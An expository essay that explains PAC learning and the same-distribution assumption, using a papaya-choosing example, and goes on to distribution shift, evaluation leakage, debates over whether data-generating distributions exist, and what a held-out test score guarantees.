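# The assumption that training and test data share a distribution, in PAC learning and in machine-learning benchmarks

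## What PAC learning guarantees and where it assumes a single distribution

Probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, is the standard mathematical account of how a machine can learn a general rule from examples. It grew out of a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Its theorems give the number of examples that are enough for a learner to probably find a rule that is right about nearly all new cases, provided the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

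Machine-learning practice relies on a similar condition. Developers compare models on benchmarks, each with a fixed task, a fixed dataset and a scoring rule, and readers often take the scores as a forecast of how a model will perform in use. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how well the benchmark's cases match those the model will be used on. PAC learning is easier to start with because the condition has an exact form there, and we can identify the step of the proof that uses it.

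### Choosing papayas

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to know which papayas in the market will taste good. The newcomer can judge a fruit's colour and softness before buying it, and after tasting some papayas, settles on a rule for choosing the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the newcomer sorts colour into five grades and softness into four, which makes 20 kinds of papaya.

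An input is one of these 20 kinds, and a label is either "tasty" or "not tasty". A hypothesis is a rule that gives a label to every kind, and H is the set of hypotheses the learner will consider. If the newcomer rules nothing out, H has 2^20 members, a little over a million, since each of the 20 kinds can have either label.

Papayas reach the newcomer according to a distribution D, which gives the probability of each possible input together with its correct label. The newcomer does not know D and learns about it only by tasting fruit. The expected error of a hypothesis h, written err_D(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new papaya drawn from D. The subscript specifies the distribution because the same hypothesis can have a low expected error under one distribution and a high one under another.

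PAC learning defines success with two small numbers: the accuracy parameter ε, which is the largest expected error the learner will tolerate, and δ, which is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding that error. δ must be above zero because no learning method can rule out a misleading sample. Even if 70% of the island's papayas taste good, every one the newcomer buys may taste bad, and a newcomer who concludes that no papaya is tasty will be wrong 70% of the time. ε must also be above zero, because a sample that is fair on the whole can still miss a rare kind of papaya.

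A set H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) that satisfy the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D under which some rule in H makes no errors. Given at least m(ε, δ) labelled examples drawn independently from D, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule h with err_D(h) ≤ ε. Statisticians call such examples i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed.

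### Valiant's 1984 proposal

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) studied "knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming" to find out which concepts a machine could acquire in a feasible number of steps. The learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns positive instances of the concept (elephants, if the concept is "elephant"), with arbitrary probabilities determined by nature. ORACLE returns whether a case the learner chooses is an instance. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a program that never accepts a non-instance and rejects only a small share of the true instances.

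The textbook version uses positive and negative examples, drops the oracle, and allows mistakes in both directions. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that some sets of rules are PAC learnable in the modern sense but not in Valiant's. Both versions, however, assume a single distribution. The 1984 paper uses the same distribution D to supply the examples and to measure the program's error. D(v) is the probability that EXAMPLES returns the case v, and the error is the sum of D(v) over the cases that the program misses.

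Valiant regarded this as a strength. A learner and its teacher need to agree only on nearly all of the "natural inputs", those that nature produces, and how their programs treat any other input "is irrelevant". Valiant also suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless, because the concepts people pass on to one another have a settled meaning only for natural cases. This view of concepts is defensible in a stable world, but it leaves open what happens when an input that was unnatural during learning later becomes common.

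### A proof for finitely many rules

When H is finite, the guarantee takes a few lines to prove. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) credits the result to work from 1987, and most textbooks contain a version of it. The proof assumes that one rule in H labels every papaya correctly, and that the learner returns any rule that fits all m papayas it has tasted. A rule is called bad if its expected error is above ε.

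1. Take one bad rule h. It labels a single papaya from D correctly with probability 1 − err_D(h), which is less than 1 − ε.
2. The m tasted papayas are independent draws from D, so the probabilities multiply, and h fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that some bad rule fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
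4. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).
5. That quantity is no larger than δ once m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, no bad rule fits the data. In that case the learner's rule is not bad, because it fits the data.

For the papayas, |H| = 2^20. Suppose the newcomer accepts an expected error of 5% and wants 99% confidence, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2^20 is about 13.86 and that of 100 is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 papayas are enough. A single bad rule fits all 370 with a probability of at most 0.95^370, or about six in a billion. With about a million rules, the probability that at least one bad rule fits them all is at most about 0.6%, which is within the 1% allowed.

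Doubling the number of rules in H adds only 14 papayas to the sample the newcomer needs, while halving ε doubles the whole sample. The proof does not cover computing time, which was half of Valiant's concern. As Servedio notes, a rule that fits the data may exist and still be very hard to find.

### The two places where D enters

The same distribution D is used to draw the examples and to define error. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states as a numbered assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the population. Step 1 of the proof depends on the shared distribution. It infers from a fact about fresh papayas (h mislabels more than a fraction ε of them) a fact about tasted ones (h labels each correctly with probability below 1 − ε), which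 is valid because both come from D. Independence is used separately, in step 2, and would fail if, say, all 370 papayas came from one tree.

Now suppose the training examples come from a distribution P and the test cases from another distribution Q. A rule h is bad if err_Q(h) > ε. The probability that it fits m training examples is (1 − err_P(h))^m, but the setup does not relate err_P(h) to err_Q(h). If err_P(h) is zero, the bad rule fits any number of training examples with probability 1. The union bound over the bad rules in H then no longer follows, because it requires each bad rule to fit the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

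Suppose the market sells only orange papayas in the dry season and only green ones after the rains, and the relation between looks and taste stays the same all year. Orange papayas make up four of the 20 kinds. By the end of the dry season, the newcomer can know the right label for those four but has no information about the other 16. That leaves 2^16, or 65,536, rules that agree with every papaya tasted, and tasting more orange ones would not eliminate any of them. Some of these rules are wrong about every green papaya, and a learner that returns any rule that fits may return one of those.

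*Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, an early survey by Kearns, Li, Valiant and a fourth co-author, uses a conjunction of four attributes to tell lions from other animals in the wild: mammal, large, clawed and four-legged. Among circus animals, "has claws" might be enough. A learner trained on circus animals could reasonably adopt this shorter rule and meet the PAC standard there, but then misclassify every house cat as a lion outside the circus.

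When P and Q differ, the PAC proof no longer applies, but the learned rule may still work. The newcomer could be lucky with the green papayas, or could know something about fruit that carries over. A shared distribution is enough for the PAC bound, but it isn't always the best choice for learning. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests), then for some learning problems, training on a different distribution works better than training on the test distribution.

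### Infinite sets of rules, and rules that are never quite right

Many useful sets of rules are infinite, so ln|H| gives no finite bound for them. If the newcomer measures colour and softness on continuous scales, for example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "tasty when the colour lies in this range and the softness in that one". The newcomer can still learn by drawing the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas seen so far. This takes at most 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples, a bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise. For the same ε and δ as before, the bound is 480 papayas.

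The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the general measure that replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For the million rules about 20 kinds of papaya it is 20, and for the rectangles it is 4. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) explains that a set of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. When some rule in H is perfect, the expected error after m examples falls roughly as d/m. No learner can do much better on every distribution. For m above d/2, every learner has some distribution on which its error exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with a probability above 1%.

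A perfect rule in H is also unlikely, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. The agnostic version of PAC learning, which the computer scientist David Haussler formalised in 1992, does not require one. Instead, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule h whose error is at most ε above the lowest in H: err_D(h) ≤ min err_D(h′) + ε, where the minimum is over all h′ in H. This weaker assumption increases the number of examples needed. For a finite H, the usual sufficient number is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which is about 15,300 for the 20 kinds of papaya, compared with 370 when H was assumed to contain a perfect rule. The guarantee is also only relative to the best rule in H, so if that rule is wrong 30% of the time, a successful learner may be wrong 35% of the time.

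Both extensions measure error under the same distribution D that generates the training examples. They therefore still assume that D stays the same after training, even when they no longer require a perfect rule.

### Any distribution, so long as it stays put

The figure of 370 does not depend on D, so it is the same whether the island grows mostly green papayas or mostly orange ones. For this reason the literature calls the guarantee distribution-free. The theory still assumes that the distribution stays fixed, which the term makes easy to miss. Kearns and colleagues made this explicit when they wrote that they assumed nothing about the distribution of examples "except that it is time-invariant".

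Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, gave the two assumptions separate names. Distribution-independence requires the algorithm to learn under an arbitrary distribution, which makes the theorem stronger. Distribution-invariance requires the examples in training and in use to have identical distributions, and the theorem does not hold without it. The guarantee holds for every distribution D, provided the same D governs both the training examples and the error.

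PAC learning can offer a guarantee that holds for any distribution D, without the learner knowing anything about D in advance, because it assumes that training and test data both come from D. Ernest Davis explained this in a review for SIAM News (2013) with the example of someone learning what a mammal is from a sample in which 99.9% of the mammals are platypuses and echidnas, the ones that lay eggs. The learner will probably conclude that mammals lay eggs. Under that distribution the conclusion is approximately correct, since nearly every mammal in the test will also be a platypus or an echidna. The same rule would fail at an ordinary zoo, where most mammals don't lay eggs.

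Servedio gives the intuition for why PAC learning allows any distribution D but uses the same D for training and testing. We may know little in advance about the settings in which a learner will have to perform, so a theory should not be limited to particular distributions. But an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may have no use for that knowledge in a rain forest.

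Bartlett and Williamson called distribution-independence too stringent and proposed that learners should only have to cope with "reasonable" distributions. They also called the invariance assumption unrealistic, and gave bounds on the number of examples when training and testing distributions differ.

Recent papers continue to relax the strict requirement that a learner succeed under every distribution. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) requires success only under distributions that an efficient process could generate. It constructs a set of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn in the standard model but only polynomially many in the relaxed one. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2025) restricts D to a known family and shows that the standard equivalences of the theory no longer hold in their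 usual form. It also remarks that the distribution-free model fails to predict the success of modern machine learning. Both papers narrow the set of permitted distributions but still assume that training and test data share one, so their results do not protect a learner whose distribution changes after training.

### Why an unchanged distribution is not enough

An example in Valiant's 1984 paper shows what else learning needs. Someone draws a small random sample from an urn holding a very large number of marbles to learn what kinds it contains. If every marble is of a different kind, the sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. If there are only S kinds, a modest sample is enough, whatever their proportions. By Valiant's bound, after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the kinds still unseen make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn with probability above 1 − 1/h. For ten kinds and h = 100, this means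 that 2,921 draws leave less than 1% of the urn in unseen kinds, with more than 99% probability.

In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), a book for general readers, Valiant returned to the urn to explain two assumptions behind all learning of this type. The invariance assumption is that the setting in which the learner applies a generalisation is not fundamentally different from the one in which it was formed. For the urn, this means that nobody swaps the marbles between the sampling and the test. The learnable regularity assumption is that there is a pattern a learner can find with a feasible amount of data and computation. An urn has such a pattern if it holds only a few kinds of marble, but not if every marble is unique, even when nobody swaps them.

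The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes the example of the urn of unique marbles. Suppose the newcomer in the papaya example now distinguishes 100 grades of colour and 100 of softness, which makes 10,000 kinds, and considers every possible rule about them. All kinds are equally common and the market never changes. The newcomer tastes 370 papayas, which leaves at least 9,630 kinds untasted. If a separate coin toss had settled the taste of each kind, any method would label the untasted kinds correctly half the time on average, so its expected error, averaged over all possible assignments of taste, would be at least 48%. There must therefore be at least one assignment for which the method's expected error is at least 48%, even though the distribution stays the same and some rule in H is perfect.

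Sutherland proves the general form for any H and any number of examples m up to half the VC dimension of H. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution under which some rule in H makes no errors, but the algorithm returns a rule with an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof uses the argument just given, with 2m equally likely inputs. The sample misses at least half of them, so the average error is at least 1/4. Since the error never exceeds 1, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

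For the 10,000 kinds of papaya, the theorem covers any sample of up to 5,000. The finite-class formula gives a guarantee only after 138,722 papayas, nearly fourteen for every kind. By then the newcomer has tasted most of what there is and is hardly generalising. The 370 papayas in the earlier example were enough because there were only 20 kinds. With 10,000 kinds, the newcomer has to assume something in advance, for instance that papayas of similar colour and softness taste alike.

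People disagree about how worrying this is. The bad distribution in the theorem depends on the algorithm and on m, so the theorem does not show that any single distribution defeats an algorithm for every m. In a related, broader result, the computer scientist David Wolpert showed that every algorithm does equally well on inputs outside its sample when performance is averaged over all possible worlds. Some readers have taken this to undermine science as a whole. Sutherland replies that "the world is not uniformly random" and that experience shows some sets of rules work better than others.

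David Hume asked why experience should be a guide to cases not yet seen. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that PAC learning has made enough progress on this problem to deserve the attention of anyone interested in induction. The answer it offers is conditional. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that any procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others, and that a standard algorithm can be justified relative to a model that the user supplies. The VC dimension of a set of rules measures how varied the rules are, but gives no information about whether any of them resembles the truth. Sutherland points out that reversing all the answers of a simple set of rules on an arbitrary collection of inputs produces a set with exactly the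 same VC dimension.

Failures of regularity and invariance also differ in how they can be detected. If the newcomer chose the wrong set of rules, they will find out by testing the chosen rule on another few dozen papayas from the same market, because it will keep getting them wrong. But the orange papayas on sale today may give no sign that the market is about to switch to green ones.

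## What it means for training, test and deployment data to share a distribution

Suppose the newcomer buys 1,000 papayas in the dry season, tastes them all, finds a rule that fits 800 of them picked at random, and tests it on the other 200. The rule will probably do well, but all 1,000 papayas were orange, so the test gives no information about the green ones that arrive in the rainy season.

This example involves three distributions. The training distribution, P_train, supplies the examples a learner fits. The test distribution, P_test, supplies the labelled examples on which someone measures the finished model's error. The deployment distribution, P_deploy, supplies the cases the model meets in actual use. There are three possible equalities between them, and each supports a different conclusion:

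- If P_train = P_test, the test shows whether the learner found a pattern in its source or only memorised examples.
- If P_test = P_deploy, the test error is a fair estimate of the error in use, whatever the model trained on.
- If P_train = P_deploy, the PAC guarantee covers the model's use.

If any two of the equalities P_train = P_test, P_test = P_deploy and P_train = P_deploy hold, so does the third. Developers can make the training and test distributions equal themselves, but they have to argue that these match the deployment distribution.

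### What a random split secures

The usual way to make training and test data share a distribution is to collect one dataset, shuffle it and split it in two. The textbook chapter *Generalization* describes the test set as a random selection of examples withheld from training. Every example has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the two parts differ only by chance, even if the data were collected badly. But the shuffle only rearranges cases already in the dataset, so the split doesn't show whether deployment data will share their distribution.

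*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, physical activity and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Holding out a random part of those samples for testing would also have given a near-perfect score, since both parts would contain sick older men and healthy students. In a clinic, however, the test would have to distinguish sick older men from healthy ones.

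Deploying a model can also change the distribution of the data it is used on. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxfords with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender uses footwear to decide who gets a loan, all applicants wear Oxfords. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from computer networks, where a forecast of congestion on a link becomes inaccurate if operators use it to reroute traffic. In such cases, P_test may equal P_deploy at release but differ from it a month later.

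### Dependent frames, independent videos

Examples can be dependent even when they all come from the same distribution. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out, the error measured on dependent examples may converge to the expected error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or may not converge to it at all.

In video data, whether examples are independent depends on what counts as one example. Suppose a team picks 100 videos at random from a large archive, each with 1,000 frames. A random frame from one of these videos has the same distribution as a random frame from any other, so the frames are identically distributed, but they are far from independent because neighbouring frames look almost the same. In the extreme case, a model is either right about every frame of a video or wrong about every frame. The 100,000 frames then give only as much information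 about its accuracy as 100 independent examples. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is 3 percentage points. With 100,000 independent frames, it would be about 0.1 percentage points.

But the team chose each video separately, so the videos are independent draws. The i.i.d. assumption can therefore hold for a distribution over videos even though it fails for frames.

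If a team splits video frames at random, near-copies of the training frames end up in the test set. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect on MPI Sintel, 23 scenes from an animated film that researchers use to train networks to separate surface colour from shading. For all three networks tested, splitting by frame gave test scores 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher than holding out whole scenes, which corresponds to a squared error about a third smaller. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels, or a factor of ten in squared error.

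Individual frames in the two parts of such a split have the same distribution (P_train = P_test), so the inflated score comes only from dependence between the two parts.

Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, found the same flaw in a system meant to let drones read the gestures of people in distress. The system's developers filmed six people, split the samples at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and reported accuracy above 99%. Holding out even one person would have removed about 17% of the group, so the 10% test set could not have consisted only of new people. A rescue drone will mostly meet people who weren't in its training data, but the test included no such people. The published curves and tables can't show how much accuracy the system would lose on someone new.

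The problem is common. Varga cites a review by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found data leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Data leakage is the broader fault of letting test information into training or otherwise failing to keep training and test data separate. Kapoor and Narayanan classify dependence between training and test samples as one type of leakage, and test sets that do not come from the distribution of scientific interest as another.

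Choosing the right unit for the split takes judgement. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of automatic cameras that photograph British wildlife, warns that one passing animal typically triggers a burst of nearly identical pictures, and that a fixed camera photographs the same background for months or years. The study therefore grouped similar images and kept each group within one part of the split. Testing on new bursts from the same cameras is sensible if the model will be used on those cameras next year, but a model meant for a different forest should be tested on cameras left out of training entirely.

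The choice of unit also affects how much data there appears to be. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which examines object detection for self-driving cars, reports its results both by frame and by drive. Its validation data from the KITTI driving dataset contain 3,769 frames but only 45 drives.

### Exchangeability

A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering the cases never changes the probability of the sequence. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. Suppose a crate holds ten tasty papayas and ten bad ones, and the newcomer eats them one after another in random order. The first is tasty with probability 1/2. If it is tasty, nine of the remaining 19 are tasty, and the probability for the second drops to 9/19, or about 47%, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable,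 because "tasty, then bad" has the same probability as "bad, then tasty", 1/2 × 10/19, and reordering a longer sequence doesn't change its probability either.

A random split makes the training and test examples exchangeable. If the dataset is a fixed crate of papayas, the split draws from it at random without replacement, so every set of 200 papayas is equally likely to become the test set. This holds whether or not the papayas in the crate were sampled from a distribution.

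Neighbouring frames of a film resemble each other more than distant ones do, so the frames are not exchangeable in the order they were shot. Shuffling the frames of the 100 videos makes them exchangeable with one another, but not with the frames of a 101st video, which come from a scene the model was not trained on. Whole videos can be exchangeable, however. If all 101 are, and the model was trained on none of them, the new one has a 1 in 101 chance of being the hardest, ignoring ties.

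### Three kinds of shift

A distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P(x|y) is the probability of input x given label y. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives a standard classification of distribution shifts by which factor changes.

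In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose 90% of orange papayas and 40% of green ones are tasty all year round, and the newcomer's rule is to buy orange and refuse green. The rule is wrong about 10% of orange papayas and 40% of green ones. In a season when 80% of the papayas are orange, its error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. When only 20% are orange, the error is 34%, although the same fraction of each color is tasty.

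In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease might give a fever to 90% of the people who have it, while 10% of healthy people have a fever for other reasons. A hospital trains a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and the model learns to diagnose the disease in anyone with a fever, with an error of 10%. In the general population, where 5% have the disease, its error is still 10%, because it is wrong about 10% of each group. A model that labeled everyone healthy would have an error of 5%. The share of feverish people who have the disease has also fallen from 90% to 32%, so most of the model's positive diagnoses are now false.

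Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose growers start picking papayas too early, so that only 30% of orange ones are tasty instead of 90%, while the stalls look the same as before, with 80% orange papayas and 20% green. The newcomer's rule now has an error of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, up from 16%. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the photographs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the photographs alone.

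These categories overlap. When each input has one certain label, a change in the proportions of the labels can count as both covariate shift and label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which P(x|y) changes too. Real changes may also combine several kinds of shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* says there is no reason to think that the inputs and their relation to the labels rarely change together, since moving all the data in one direction can change both. For example, a thermometer might start reading one degree too high.

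### How far a fixed model's error can move

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. For infinite sets of events, the maximum in its definition becomes a supremum.

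The distance limits how much a model's error can change, and the proof is short. Take a fixed model f and let A be the set of cases, each an input with its correct label, that f gets wrong. The model's error under P is P(A), and its error under Q is Q(A). As Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, also notes, the difference between the two errors is therefore a difference in the probability of a single event. The distance is the largest such difference over all events, so

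|err_P(f) − err_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

A model with 5% error on the test distribution therefore has at most 15% error on a deployment distribution at distance 0.10. The bound holds regardless of how the model was built or what data it was trained on. A lemma in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) bounds the difference between averages under two distributions in the same way for any score between 0 and 1, which covers tasks graded with partial credit.

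The distances for the three examples of shift are easy to work out from the percentages given.

| Example | Error before | Error after | Change in error | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: fewer orange papayas | 16% | 34% | 18 points | 0.60 |
| Label shift: the disease becomes rarer | 10% | 10% | none | 0.45 |
| Concept shift: growers pick too early | 16% | 64% | 48 points | 0.48 |

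In the early-picking example, the error changes by as much as the distance between the distributions allows, so no general bound based only on this distance could be tighter. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) confirms this with a construction in which a fixed classifier's error moves from δ to 1 − δ, a change equal to the distance between the two distributions. In the disease example, the distance is large but the error does not change.

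The bound can also be useless. If every photograph in deployment carries a date stamp and no test photograph does, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error at all, even for a model that ignores the stamp. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the measure overly strict because it covers every possible event, including events unrelated to the model's mistakes. They add that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their version is twice the distance defined here, so 0.10 here is 0.20 in their notation.

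### Whether there is a true distribution

All of this assumes that the distributions P_train, P_test and P_deploy exist. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) is more cautious and calls the joint distribution of inputs and labels "a theoretical construct". Höltgen and Williamson (2026) go further in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, arguing that no true distribution generates data about people and that machine-learning researchers should stop writing as if one did.

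Höltgen and Williamson begin with coins and roulette wheels, where belief in true probabilities is strongest. They argue that the odds on a roulette wheel seem objective only because extra information rarely helps a gambler improve on them. Social data lack even this stability. In their view, even a record of the whole population, say everyone in the United States over ten years, would not give a true distribution, because the choice of period is arbitrary. For a rare combination of attributes, the share of people who commit a crime could be quite different over 20 years than over ten, and nothing in the data shows which period is right.

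Reproducing such a record would also be a poor goal for a learner. In another of their examples, only three people among millions have a very favourable credit profile, and two of them happened to default. The "true" probability of default for that profile would be 2/3, but a sensible lender would rely on the broader pattern that people with high incomes usually repay. The record also mixes past and future cases, while in practice a model never encounters the same event twice.

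Höltgen and Williamson tested how much the choice of population matters by predicting incomes from US census data in the four largest states. They trained pairs of models, one on records from 2017 and the other on those same records plus data from 2014 to 2016. For carefully tuned models built from many decision trees, about 10% of the two models' predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10%. Predictions differed more in smaller states and less with coarser models. Accuracy hardly depended on the training period.

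The result is good evidence that a model's prediction for an individual is not a measurement of that person's real chances. It is weaker evidence that no true distribution exists, because two models trained on different samples from one fixed distribution would also disagree about some people. The steady accuracy matters because PAC learning and benchmarks are both about average error. In a separate experiment that bears more directly on average error, the same researchers trained models on 2014 data and tested them on later years, and performance fell with each year.

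They also think the belief does practical harm. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". In their view, no such chances existed, and the service needed to justify its choices of data, attributes and time period directly.

### A learning theorem without a distribution

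If distributions are fictions, one might wonder why learning theory works at all. Höltgen and Williamson answer with a theorem about finite populations, adapted from Vapnik's work. Take a population of l + k labelled cases, of which the learner sees l, and a set of rules with VC dimension h. Provided that k ≥ l > 2/ε, the share of possible draws in which any rule's error on the k unseen cases differs from its error on the l seen cases by more than ε is less than

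9 × (2l)^h / h! × e^(−ε²l/4).

The rectangle rules about papayas have VC dimension 4, so at ε = 0.1 a draw of 18,300 from a population at least twice that size is enough to make this share less than 1%. The theorem counts the ways of dividing a list and involves no probabilities. It shows that in nearly all of these divisions, the seen cases are a good guide to the unseen ones.

Suppose there are 20 papayas, ten orange and ten green, and a rule is right about every orange one and wrong about every green one. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten papayas to taste, and only 2,126 of them, about 1.2%, include two or fewer green ones. One of these is the draw of all ten orange papayas, in which the rule is right about every papaya tasted and wrong about every one that remains. A newcomer who arrives in the dry season gets exactly that draw. The count is correct, but 1.2% is not the newcomer's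 risk, because the season determined which papayas came first.

Turning the share of bad draws into a probability of error requires assuming that every draw was equally likely, which is a form of exchangeability. Höltgen and Williamson call this "an additional assumption". Their theorem therefore still relies on the same-distribution assumption, in the form of the claim that the cases seen so far were a typical draw from the population of interest. A survey organisation can make that claim true by choosing people at random from a complete list, but nobody can sample at random from cases that have not happened yet. Höltgen and Williamson accept that forecasts of absolute accuracy need some assumption about the future.

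The finite version does have the advantage that anyone using it must name the population, for example "applicants in Texas from 2017 to 2019". Others can then check or dispute whether the sample was typical of that population. An author who writes "drawn from the true distribution" can avoid naming one.

### Distributions as useful idealisations

The statistician David Spiegelhalter agrees that probabilities are not objective features of the world. *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) quotes a passage in which he describes any numerical probability as a construction that rests on judgement and often doubtful assumptions. But he concludes, as reported in FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, that "it is often useful to act as if it does".

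A theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives this attitude a firm basis. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* explains it with an urn of red and other marbles in unknown proportions. If a person regards the draws as exchangeable, and the sequence could continue forever, they will reason exactly as if the urn had a fixed but unknown chance of yielding red and each draw gave evidence about that chance. They don't have to believe that the chance is real. If they instead treated the draws as independent with known odds, a hundred red marbles in a row would not make another red seem any more likely.

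On this reading, "the data come from one distribution" is shorthand for a judgement that the order of the cases doesn't matter. That judgement can be well or badly founded. Spiegelhalter compares a coin that one has examined carefully and seen bounce on a hard surface with a coin that a shady character produces and flips lazily. One may assign heads a probability of one half in both cases, but with much better justification in the first.

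The vocabulary of shift is also still usable, despite Höltgen and Williamson's objection that it compares two abstract entities instead of two groups of people. Each example of shift given above works just as well with shares of a finite list in place of probabilities. The total variation distance then becomes the largest difference, over all groups of cases, between a group's share of one list and its share of the other.

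The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the idealisation is safe. Höltgen and Williamson accept it for gambling devices and random-number generators, and reject it for predictions about people. They place language in between, because they think many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to do little harm, despite problems such as the treatment of dialects.

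## What a held-out test score establishes

When a developer reports that a model is 95% accurate, the figure rarely comes from a PAC guarantee. A small neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules. Even if one of those rules were perfect, the formula for finite sets of rules would require about 444 million training examples to ensure an expected error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Networks of that size often do well after training on tens of thousands of examples, but developers can't use the formula to show in advance that they will.

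Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and count the finished model's mistakes on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that most machine-learning practice relies on this check rather than on formal guarantees for learning algorithms. The check has its own guarantee, with a shorter proof and different conditions.

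### The margin of error for one model

Suppose a model f is complete before anyone draws the test cases, and the n test cases are independent draws from P_test. On each case, f errs with the same probability, which is its expected error under P_test. Counting its mistakes is therefore like counting heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the share of heads is likely to be from the coin's true bias:

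Pr(|test error − expected error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. With the 200 papayas the newcomer kept for testing, it is 9.6 points.

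This formula doesn't include the training data or the set of possible rules, so the argument is the same for a neural network, a rule copied from a book or a guess. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that a model can be tested on a problem even if it hasn't been trained for it. In the comments on the blog post *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, its author imagines a sealed box that takes inputs and returns predictions. A user can bound the box's error rate from its answers on independent test cases without opening it.

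According to the same comment, the bound works for error rates because no single case can count for more than one mistake. Some scores, such as log-loss, have no such ceiling. The log-loss penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the model's confidence approaches certainty, so one rare case can outweigh thousands of others. No bound of this kind holds for log-loss without further assumptions.

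Hoeffding's margin for an error rate is conservative because it must hold whatever the true error is. If a model errs on about 5% of cases, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 test cases.

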